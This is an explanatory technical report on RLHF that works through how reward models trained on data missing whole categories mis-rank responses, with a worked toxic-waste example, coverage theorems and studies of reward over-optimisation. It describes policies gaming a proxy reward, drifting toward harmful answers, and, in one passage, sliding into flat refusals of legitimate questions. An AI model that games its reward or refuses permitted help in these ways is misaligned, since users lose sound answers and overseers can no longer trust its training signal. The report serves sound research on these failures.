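# How a reward model trained on limited categories leads a policy astray in RLHF

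## How a reward model is trained and how it steers a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, but most people can pick the better of two answers. RLHF uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. RLHF then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

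Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. It became well known in chatbots through InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). For mathematics and coding, developers can now often let a program check the answer and reward the model directly. That works only where a checker exists, and Liu, Shi and Sun regard it as a complement to RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), because helpfulness, tone and safety still need human preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, puts RLHF first in its sequence of reinforcement learning stages.

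The policy is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. RLHF changes these probabilities in three stages.

### From demonstrations to scores

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the base policy, which is the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

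Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone there is no single right answer. So in the next stage, reward modelling, people only compare responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model trained on these comparisons is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of predicting the next word.

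To get from a choice to a number, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, then

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference, or reward gap, is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose A. A gap of zero would mean an even split.

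Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y_w the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected, it minimises the logistic loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the labeller chose A in the example, the loss is 0.20 and the scores need little adjustment. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient with respect to the reward gap is about four and a half times as large.

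This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would fit the labeller's choice as well as 2.0 and 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that one can even add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss. A score of 3 for an answer to a cooking question and 1 for an answer to a legal question therefore doesn't show which answer is better.

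The loss constrains the gap between two responses' scores only where labellers compared the responses, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. If labellers never judged a certain kind of prompt, the loss contains no term for it. The reward model still gives any text a score, but here it extrapolates from whatever features predicted human choices elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher everywhere, including where length no longer helps.

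Many different reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons, even if every label is correct and the set is infinitely large. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to sort RLHF's problems into those with the feedback, the reward model and the policy, and it listed this ambiguity as fundamental.

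### What reinforcement learning maximises

In the last stage the policy generates responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy in small steps. The steps aim to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base).

Expected reward is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompts used in this stage. On its own, this term would move probability without limit towards the responses the reward model scores highest.

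The other term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each response is under the policy as under the base policy. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.23 from its score. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base policy.

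The penalty is used because the reward model is most reliable on text similar to what it was trained on. Casper and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which policies trained without the penalty often ended up producing nonsense. But the penalty measures only distance, so it is as large for a move towards a worse response as for an equally large move towards a better one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

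Training a reward model requires human labels, but the reinforcement learning stage needs only prompts. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore add new kinds of request to the reinforcement learning stage with almost no extra work, and nothing in the objective indicates that the reward model was never trained on comparisons of that kind.

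### Proxy, true and gold reward

The true reward is what people actually want from a response. Training has no direct access to it, so the reward model's score serves as a proxy reward. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy plus an error, and stress that the average size of the error is a poor guide to safety. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it can steer the policy to the responses that the proxy overrates. A reward model could be accurate on nearly every comparison in its test set and still fail on the few kinds of response that training ends up favouring.

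When this goes far enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy was the wrong target.

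Observing the fall requires a measure of the true reward. Human judgement is an expensive one, because the effects are often small and tracing a whole curve takes many measurements, each with many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they trained policies on the proxies, the gold score first rose and later fell.

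The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) explain that this size difference mimics how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture. Researchers can use the same design to study missing categories by training a gold model on every category and a proxy on only some of them, then checking where their scores differ.

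The gold reward is still a substitute for what people intend. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out any gap between that intent and what labellers choose. The experiment also can't reveal any errors that the gold model shares with the proxy.

### How categories go missing

In this report, a category is a kind of prompt or response, defined for example by its language, type of task or type of harm. Coverage is how well the reward model's training data represent the prompts and responses it will later score. A category is uncovered if those data contain no comparisons, or almost none, from it.

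Some gaps come from the source of the prompts. InstructGPT's prompts were mostly requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's testing interface. Of the requests used for the reward model, 45.6% were for generated text such as stories, and only 1.9% were for extracting information from a document. Over 96% of the dataset was in English, and labellers had instructions to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear.

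Annotation guidelines remove other categories on purpose. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which are public and widely used, show how. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024) told annotators to flag tasks that contained personal data, substantial non-English text or coding, and to leave them unrated. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which added comparisons to that collection, confirms that it contains no unsafe content. The successor described by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, brought in code and 13 languages besides English, but its annotators still had to skip a long list:

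- requests for unsafe content
- medical, legal, financial or insurance advice
- answers of more than 2,000 words
- anything that needed internet access or files on a computer

The rule applied regardless of the user's intention. It covered a novelist's question about a character's makeshift bomb and a request for a dialogue between a psychologist and a patient at risk of self-harm. A reward model trained only on this dataset would have no direct evidence about which answer to such a request is the careful one.

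Preference datasets often lack languages other than English. Wang and colleagues compare their dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, with eight earlier general-purpose preference datasets, seven of which are English only. A dataset can also include a language but have few examples of it. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the 8,063 multilingual samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, or roughly 170 comparisons.

Sometimes the tasks a policy performs change after the reward model's training data has been labelled. Language models now call external tools and carry out tasks over many steps, while most reward models learned from ordinary prose. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) found that such reward models often misjudge tool calls, where the only mistake may be one wrong value. The usual tests may miss this problem. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) notes that the standard RewardBench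 tests cover chat, reasoning and safety, and adds a benchmark for long sequences of agent actions.

Gaps in training data can also spread from one developer to the next. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs that include HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 data, so the model misses the categories those datasets exclude unless the other pairs cover them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model, directly or indirectly, or use very similar training data. Agreement among such models is weak evidence that they are right about a category none of them was trained on.

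### Missing categories, noisy labels and biased labellers

A missing category is one of several causes of a bad proxy. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi et al., 2025) lists annotation noise and bias alongside limited coverage, and each calls for its own remedy.

Noise is disagreement and error in the existing labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from several projects. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from honest differences of opinion. Having several people judge the same pair helps with carelessness. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best.

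Bias is a leaning that labellers share. Lambert notes that preference data can give too much weight to responses that sound supportive or confident, which teaches a policy to agree with the user. Instructions can also bias labels. For potentially harmful requests, InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness in the training data, although truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluation. The reward model could therefore learn to favour helpfulness over harmlessness on harmful requests even when the data included them.

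Hiring ten times as many labellers from the same pool and giving them the same prompts would average out random mistakes. But the reward model would learn the labellers' shared bias more precisely, and the data would still lack the same category. An experiment that flips labels at random therefore provides little evidence about coverage, even if its policy goes wrong in a similar way.

### Two claims to test

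The mathematics so far does not establish that reward models err in uncovered categories, or that such errors make a good base policy worse. These are separate claims, though discussions of coverage often conflate them. What a model learns in one category may carry over to another. Ouyang and colleagues saw some of this in their finished policy, which could often follow instructions about code and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data.

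An error in the reward doesn't have to harm the policy. The reward model might overrate every response to a prompt by the same amount, which leaves the differences between their rewards unchanged. It might misrank responses that the policy almost never produces, or β might be large enough to keep the policy where it was. Harm is most worrying when a base policy already does well and the proxy comes from noisy or limited data on a related but different task, which is the situation Liu and colleagues examine in *Targeting Misalignment*.

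The two claims also need different evidence. To show that reward models err in uncovered categories, researchers need only collect reliable comparisons from such a category and count how often the scores disagree with them. To show that those errors make a good base policy worse, they must train the policy on the faulty reward and compare the result with the original in the uncovered category, using human judgement or a gold reward.

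## How a scoring error in one category changes a competent policy

The reinforcement learning stage maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. This objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability that a fully trained policy would assign to each response, for any reward model and base policy. One can therefore calculate how much a scoring error would change a policy that behaved well before training.

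Suppose a user asks how to dump toxic waste without getting caught. The base policy gives a safe response 98% of the time and a harmful one 2% of the time. The reward model wasn't trained on this category of request, and it mistakenly scores the harmful response 3 points higher than the safe one.

### The exact solution

For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

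Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_base(y)),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_base(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since λ and β are the same for every response, r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_base(y)) must also be the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to that response would improve the objective. Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy

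π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, proves the result differently. It shows that maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is zero only if the two are identical, so no other policy does equally well. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula for π* to the Boltzmann distribution in physics, where temperature plays the role of β. When β is low, nearly all the probability is on the highest-scoring responses.

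Z(x) cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_base(A) / π_base(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Training multiplies the base policy's odds by exp(reward gap / β). In the example, the base odds of a harmful response are 2 to 98, or about 0.02, and the reward gap is 3. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by exp(3), which is about 20, and the harmful share rises from 2% to 29%. With β = 2 it rises to only 8%, and with β = 0.5 it reaches 89%.

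The penalty explains why the policy stops at 29% when β = 1. If the safe response scores 0 and the harmful one scores 3, the base policy has an expected reward of 0.06 and no penalty. At 29%, the expected reward is 0.87 and the penalty is 0.55, which leaves 0.32. A policy that always gave the harmful response would do worse than the base policy, because its reward would be 3 and its penalty 3.9.

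The two responses become equally likely at a score gap of log 49, or about 3.9, when β = 1, and at a gap of only 0.39 when β = 0.1. Whether a given β is large depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling both β and every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that low penalties are common in practice, and that the optimal policy then tends to concentrate on a few responses.

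### Constant errors and ranking errors

Now suppose the reward model overrates every response about toxic waste by 10 points. The harmful response scores 13 and the safe one 10, but the gap is still 3, so the harmful share still ends at 29%. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding the same amount f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), and the two factors cancel.

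A reward model's scores can be far from the true reward throughout a category without changing the optimal policy, as long as they are all off by the same amount. This constant error can still make training less stable because it adds noise to the gradient estimates. Algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the score to limit this noise.

An error in the size of a gap is also fairly mild if the ranking is right. Suppose the safe response is truly 3 points better than the harmful one. Training on the true reward with β = 1 would reduce the harmful share from 2% to 0.1%. If the reward model scores the safe response only 1 point higher, the share falls to 0.7%, so the policy still improves, but by less. The same holds with many responses. If the reward model ranks all responses to a prompt correctly, exp(r/β) is larger for better responses, so the optimal policy's average true reward on that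 prompt is at least as high as the base policy's.

A reward model can make a policy worse on a prompt only if it ranks some responses to that prompt in the wrong order. Even then, the harm may be small if those responses are nearly equal in quality or if the reward gaps between other responses are correct.

### The account in *RLHF Deciphered*

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies the exponential solution to prompts outside the reward model's training data. It defines context coverage as the share of possible prompts for which people gave feedback, and output coverage as the share of possible responses that people judged for those prompts. A language model may have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes the number of possible texts so large that both shares are close to zero for any real dataset.

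These ratios treat all unseen prompts alike, although a reward model will probably handle a new wording of a familiar request much better than a request from a missing category. Theorems about coverage use finer measures.

Chaudhari and colleagues then assume that the reward model is exactly right on the prompts it learned from, so any shortfall in the trained policy must come from unfamiliar prompts. They warn that the policy's responses to these prompts "may be arbitrarily misaligned with human preferences". They measure the shortfall by comparing the policy with one trained on the true reward. For each response to an unfamiliar prompt, they take the difference between exp(true reward/β) and exp(proxy reward/β), and weight it by the response's base probability and true reward.

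This formula leaves out Z(x), so it counts constant errors as harmful. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus 5 for every response, the two exponentials would differ by a factor of 148 at β = 1, and the formula would give a large shortfall even though the two policies would be identical.

Comparing the trained policy with an ideally trained one also can't show whether training made the base policy worse. If the reward model scored the safe and harmful responses equally, the harmful share would stay at the base policy's 2%. That is higher than the 0.1% that training on the true reward would achieve, but no worse than before training. The share rises above 2% only if the reward model scores the harmful response higher than the safe one.

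Chaudhari and colleagues also point out a trade-off that doesn't depend on the flaw in their formula. A larger β limits both the damage on unfamiliar prompts and the improvement on familiar ones.

### What a strong base policy protects against

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. A strong base policy is then a confident prior, which takes more evidence to overturn, but evidence for the harmful response always moves the policy towards that response.

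Suppose a better base policy gives the harmful response only 0.02% of the time, a hundredth of the original rate. With the same gap of 3 and β = 1, the share rises about twentyfold to 0.4%, which may be tolerable, but with β = 0.5 it reaches 7.5%. At β = 1, the gap at which the two responses become equally likely is 8.5 for this policy, up from 3.9 for the original.

A strong base policy also slows training, because the algorithm learns from responses the policy produces. In 1,000 responses to requests of this kind, the original base policy would produce about 20 harmful ones that the reward model would score too highly, while the stronger one would most likely produce none.

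*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified policy. If the base policy gives the wrongly scored responses a low enough total probability, then training on the proxy and training on the true reward lead to nearly the same policy after a fixed amount of training. The proof uses exact gradients, so the result doesn't depend on which responses happen to be sampled. However, the maximum probability the theorem allows for these responses shrinks exponentially with training time, so a harmful share of 2% may well be too high for it to apply.

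### Rewarding harm and penalising safety

A reward model can rank responses wrongly by scoring a harmful one too high or a safe one too low. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu and colleagues give an example of each from harm categories missing from the training data of both the policy and the reward model. A response with advice on secretly disposing of toxic chemicals scored 3.91. A response stressing the need for informed consent, given to a prompt about how to trick people into military service, scored −3.69. Liu and colleagues suggest that spurious features of the text may have affected the scores.

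The two scores are for different prompts, so they aren't comparable. Either score alone also isn't enough to predict how far training would move the policy, because that depends on how the reward model scores other responses to the same prompt.

With only two possible responses, it makes no difference which score is wrong, because only the gap matters. With more responses it does. Suppose the 98% of safe responses in the example consist of 58% careful answers, which explain legal disposal, and 40% flat refusals. If the reward model overrates only the harmful response by 3 points, the harmful share again rises to 29% at β = 1. If it instead underrates only the careful answer by 3 points, and scores the other two equally, the shares become:

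- careful answers: 6%
- flat refusals: 89%
- harmful responses: 4.5%

The share of harmful responses more than doubles, but the main effect is that the policy refuses to help people who may have a legitimate question. A test that counted only harmful responses would miss most of the change.

Some wrongly low scores do no harm. Shang and colleagues show that a response scoring below the policy's current average generally won't gain probability, so how far below often doesn't matter. An error can even help. In one of their simulations, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, the policy concentrated on it and stalled. Wrongly giving the mediocre response −1 led the policy straight to the best one.

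A competent base policy has less to gain from a scoring error. Its most likely responses are usually good already, so a score that pushes it away from them is more likely to make its responses worse.

### Why a reward model would rank the harmful response higher

A reward model applies what it learned from the comparisons it was trained on to unfamiliar text. In their 2026 survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response. LLaMA 7B, for instance, represents a text with 4,096 numbers. Training sets the weights according to how these features differ between the responses people chose and those they rejected.

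A simple reward model might score responses on only three features: how detailed they are, how cooperative they sound, and whether they help someone do harm. If the training data contain only ordinary requests and labellers tend to choose detailed, cooperative answers, the model might learn to give 1 point for detail and 2 points for a cooperative tone. None of the responses helps anyone do harm, so the data provide no evidence about the third feature's weight, which might stay near zero.

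The reward model then scores responses to the question about toxic waste. It gives the harmful answer 3 points more than a refusal, as in the example, because the harmful answer is detailed and friendly, while the refusal is short and uncooperative.

Real features are harder to interpret, but reward models rely heavily on superficial ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. The researchers rewrote responses to add one feature at a time, such as jargon, vagueness or flattery, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in over 50%.

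The training data seem to have contributed. When only one of two responses used jargon, the annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one used lists or similar structure, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the test pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used different pairs for the two measurements, and people also liked structure in the test pairs, so the increase is not all error. The jargon result is clearer evidence of a learned shortcut. Most of the test questions were everyday ones, which suggests that a reward model can rely too much on such features even when the questions are familiar.

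Reinforcement learning can turn a reward model's mild preference for a feature into near-constant use of that feature by the policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choosing structured answers 65.5% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. If a reward model learned that gap and the base policy used lists in 20% of its answers, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 would use them in 99%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF also strongly amplifies a slight preference in the data for longer answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives conditions under which the exponential reweighting behind this calculation amplifies errors in the reward.

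A missing category doesn't always lead to a wrong ranking. If the training data included comparisons about violence, the reward model might have learned that people reject responses that help someone cause injury. It might then represent advice on dumping toxic waste similarly and penalise it too. Preferences about harm can spread between topics. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on synthetic pairs from eight areas of advice, such as medicine, law and home safety, and a learned preference for harmful advice carried over to open-ended general questions. A preference for safe advice might carry over in the same way.

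### Direct mis-scoring and spillover

In the toxic-waste example, the request is one of the prompts used for reinforcement learning. The reward model ranks the policy's responses wrongly, and training moves the policy toward the ones ranked higher. A developer could prevent this direct mis-scoring by removing all such prompts from reinforcement learning.

Leaving toxic waste prompts out of the policy's training might not protect it. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on recipes can change its answers about toxic waste. This spillover could happen even if the reward model scored every recipe correctly. If detailed and obliging answers to cooking questions earn high rewards, the policy may become more detailed and obliging in general.

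Shang and colleagues derive an equation that shows how this works among responses to a single prompt. In their simplified policy, each response y has a feature vector φ(y) and a logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the other responses. During training, the logit of y changes at the rate

π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z)·φ(y),

where the sum runs over all other responses z, and A is a response's reward minus the policy's current average reward. The first term is the effect of the response's own score. The sum is the effect of every other response, which is large if the features are similar. A response can therefore become more likely because similar responses scored well, even if its own score is below average.

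Their analysis doesn't cover several prompts at once, but shared parameters connect responses to different prompts in much the same way. Spillover can also be useful, since a policy that learns caution about weapons may become more careful about toxic waste. Experiments are needed to determine its strength and direction.

To find the cause of a failure, researchers can train one policy with prompts from the uncovered category and another without them. If behaviour in that category gets worse only in the policy trained on those prompts, direct mis-scoring is the likely cause. If it gets worse in both policies, spillover must be at least part of the cause.

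### How an average hides the fault

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of test comparisons in which it ranks the better response higher. Suppose it is 90% accurate on the 95% of prompts that its training data cover, and 30% accurate on the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%.

The reward model's overall accuracy is 87%, only 3 points lower than if it were 90% accurate everywhere. But in the uncovered category, it ranks the worse response higher in 70% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. If the test set also lacks that category, the reported accuracy will be 90%.

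Errors are especially serious when they make a grader worse than chance. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a grader that passes or fails each answer. If it passes good answers at a higher rate than bad ones, good answers eventually take over, and errors mostly affect how long this takes. If it passes bad answers at a higher rate, bad answers take over. When they trained a small language model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, its accuracy rose or fell as the analysis predicted.

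A grader that passes 30% of good answers and 70% of bad ones has a value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If 5% of prompts had such a grader and the rest had one that passed 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the average value would be 0.74. Despite this high average, training on those 5% of prompts would push the policy toward bad answers. The theory of Rad and colleagues covers one prompt at a time and leaves out the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how far learning on the other prompts would counteract this.

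The trained policy's overall record can be just as misleading. Suppose the base policy gives a harmful response to 2% of all requests. The reward model puts the safe response ahead by 3 points in the covered categories and the harmful one ahead by 3 points in the uncovered category, which makes up 5% of requests. The exact solution gives these harmful shares:

| Policy | Uncovered category | Covered categories | All requests |
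|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Trained, β = 2 | 8.4% | 0.45% | 0.85% |
| Trained, β = 1 | 29% | 0.10% | 1.55% |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 89% | 0.005% | 4.5% |

With β = 1, harmful responses become less common overall but more than 14 times as common as before in the uncovered category. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would conclude that training had made the policy safer. With β = 0.5, the problem is visible in the overall rate, but by then the policy gives harmful responses to most requests in the uncovered category.

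Accuracy also doesn't account for the size of the gaps between scores, whether the policy is likely to produce the responses, or how training will affect them. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They also adjusted the accuracy measure so that it didn't penalize errors that are harmless according to their theory. This usually improved the correlation, but it remained weak.

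### Limits of the formula

The exponential solution describes the end point of perfect optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it an idealised form of reinforcement learning and approximates it without training a policy, by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt from the base policy and reweighting them by their exponentiated scores. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how much damage a scoring error would do in one category. They would have to sample enough responses to include the rare harmful ones, and the estimate would leave out spillover.

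Real training usually stops before the end point. A policy that would eventually give 29% harmful responses may give only 5% when the developer stops training, particularly if the base policy rarely produced them. The formula can therefore overstate the damage from a short run.

The damage can also be greater than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of every response to every prompt independently. A neural network can't, because it uses the same limited set of parameters for all prompts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the case where a network can't represent the optimal policy and β is small. Training then tends to collapse onto a few responses, because learning to repeat one high-scoring response is much easier than matching the whole optimal distribution. If the reward model gives its highest scores to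 harmful responses, the policy could collapse onto those, even where the exact solution would have kept some of the base policy's safe responses.

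## What has been proved about preference data with gaps

The calculations so far assumed a particular scoring error. Statistical theory starts from the comparisons people made and describes how large the errors could be and how much they could affect the policy. Most theorems measure this effect as regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy under the true reward. Like the shortfall that Chaudhari and colleagues measure, a large regret doesn't by itself show that training made the base policy worse.

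### More data in the wrong place

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies the simple kind of reward model described earlier, whose score is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. It assumes that the true reward has the same form with weights θ*, that the features and weights are bounded, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates the weights in the usual way, by minimising the logistic loss.

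Their first result is reassuring. With n comparisons and d features, the estimated weights satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ and apart from a small regularisation term,

typical error in the reward gap ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant. The left side is the root-mean-square error over the pairs that people compared. The proof has two steps. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is pure label noise, which averages out as n grows. The loss also curves upwards in every direction in which the compared pairs differ, so its minimum must be close to the true weights in those directions. In any other direction the loss is flat, and the theorem gives no control.

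A small example shows how much this leaves open. There are four responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. C is better than B, but under the Bradley-Terry model people still choose B with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If they choose B, the only evidence about the first weight points the wrong way, and the estimator makes that weight as large as the bounds allow. The last column gives the resulting scores for large n. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response picks A, whose true reward is 1.0 lower than D's.

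Zhu and colleagues get an expected shortfall of 0.13 by multiplying a 0.26 chance of the misleading label, a factor of 0.5 for chance in the other comparisons, and a loss of 1. They use 0.1 in the theorem. The true shortfall is about 0.27 for large n and never falls as n grows.

The estimator still converges by the measure in the first result, because the first weight, though wrong by 2.36, affects only one pair in n. With 10,000 comparisons, its error contributes 0.024 to the root-mean-square error.

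The failure persists as the dataset grows only because all the extra data compare A with B. If even 1% of comparisons were between B and C, the estimator would learn the first weight given enough data. The example therefore applies to a developer who adds more comparisons of the same kind.

The theorem also concerns a policy that maximises the estimated reward with no KL penalty. Suppose instead that training includes the penalty and that the base policy gives D 98% of the time and A 2%. By the odds formula, training would raise A's share to only 7% with β = 1, but to almost 100% with β = 0.1.

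### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues show that using the same data differently avoids the failure. Their method keeps every set of weights that is plausible given the comparisons, scores each policy by the lowest reward any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. This approach, called pessimism, amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward. The penalty is large when a policy's responses depend on weights about which the data contain little evidence.

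In the example, the scores of A and B depend on the first weight, and only one comparison gives information about that weight. The penalty on A and B stays large no matter how many times people compare them. D's penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the method settles on D, and its shortfall shrinks at the same rate.

Nobody compared D with anything, but D differs from C by one unit of the second feature, just as A differs from B, and people compared A with B many times. A response can therefore be well covered without appearing in the data, as long as its features vary across the responses that do. Zhu and colleagues note that an active learning scheme would choose what to label next by looking for pairs whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover worst.

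Pessimism needs the data to cover only one policy well, the one its result is compared against. The theorem allows this to be any policy, including the base policy, and allows features to be measured from any reference point. If the reference point is the base policy's average features, the base policy's guaranteed improvement is exactly zero. The method picks the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement, so with probability 1 − δ the result is at least as good as the base policy. This guarantee applies to the average over all prompts, so a rare category could still get worse if the others gain enough.

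Nobody can compute the set of plausible weights exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data represent. It is a loose substitute, because pessimism penalizes missing evidence, whereas the KL penalty grows with distance from the base policy even when thousands of comparisons support the move.

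### Global and partial coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study how much protection the KL penalty gives. They assume that the labelled responses come from the base policy and that the prompts come from the same distribution throughout. They compare two conditions on the base policy.

Global coverage requires a constant C such that

π(y|x) ≤ C × π_base(y|x)

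for every prompt, every response and every possible policy π. A policy could always give the same response, so C must be at least 1 divided by the base probability of the rarest one. In the toxic-waste example, where the base policy gives the harmful response 2% of the time, C is 50. For a language model that can write millions of different texts, C is astronomically large.

Partial coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the base policy. Song and colleagues prove that this is enough for RLHF if the learned reward is bounded. If every score lies between −R and R, the trained policy satisfies

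KL(π ‖ π_base) ≤ 2R / β.

The trained policy must do at least as well on the training objective as the base policy, whose penalty is zero. Its expected reward can be at most 2R higher, so its penalty, β times the divergence, can't exceed 2R. The policy therefore stays in the region where partial coverage applies. No policy in that region makes any response more than C times as likely as the base policy does, which limits how far training can magnify the reward model's errors. The regret is at most a constant times C√E, where E is the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses.

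This argument fails without a bound on the scores. Suppose the base policy gives a certain response one time in a billion. Always giving it would incur a penalty of 20.7β. If β = 1 and the reward model scores that response 30 points above everything else, the optimal policy gives it more than 99.9% of the time. Developers often clip or normalise scores during training, so it is realistic to assume a bound.

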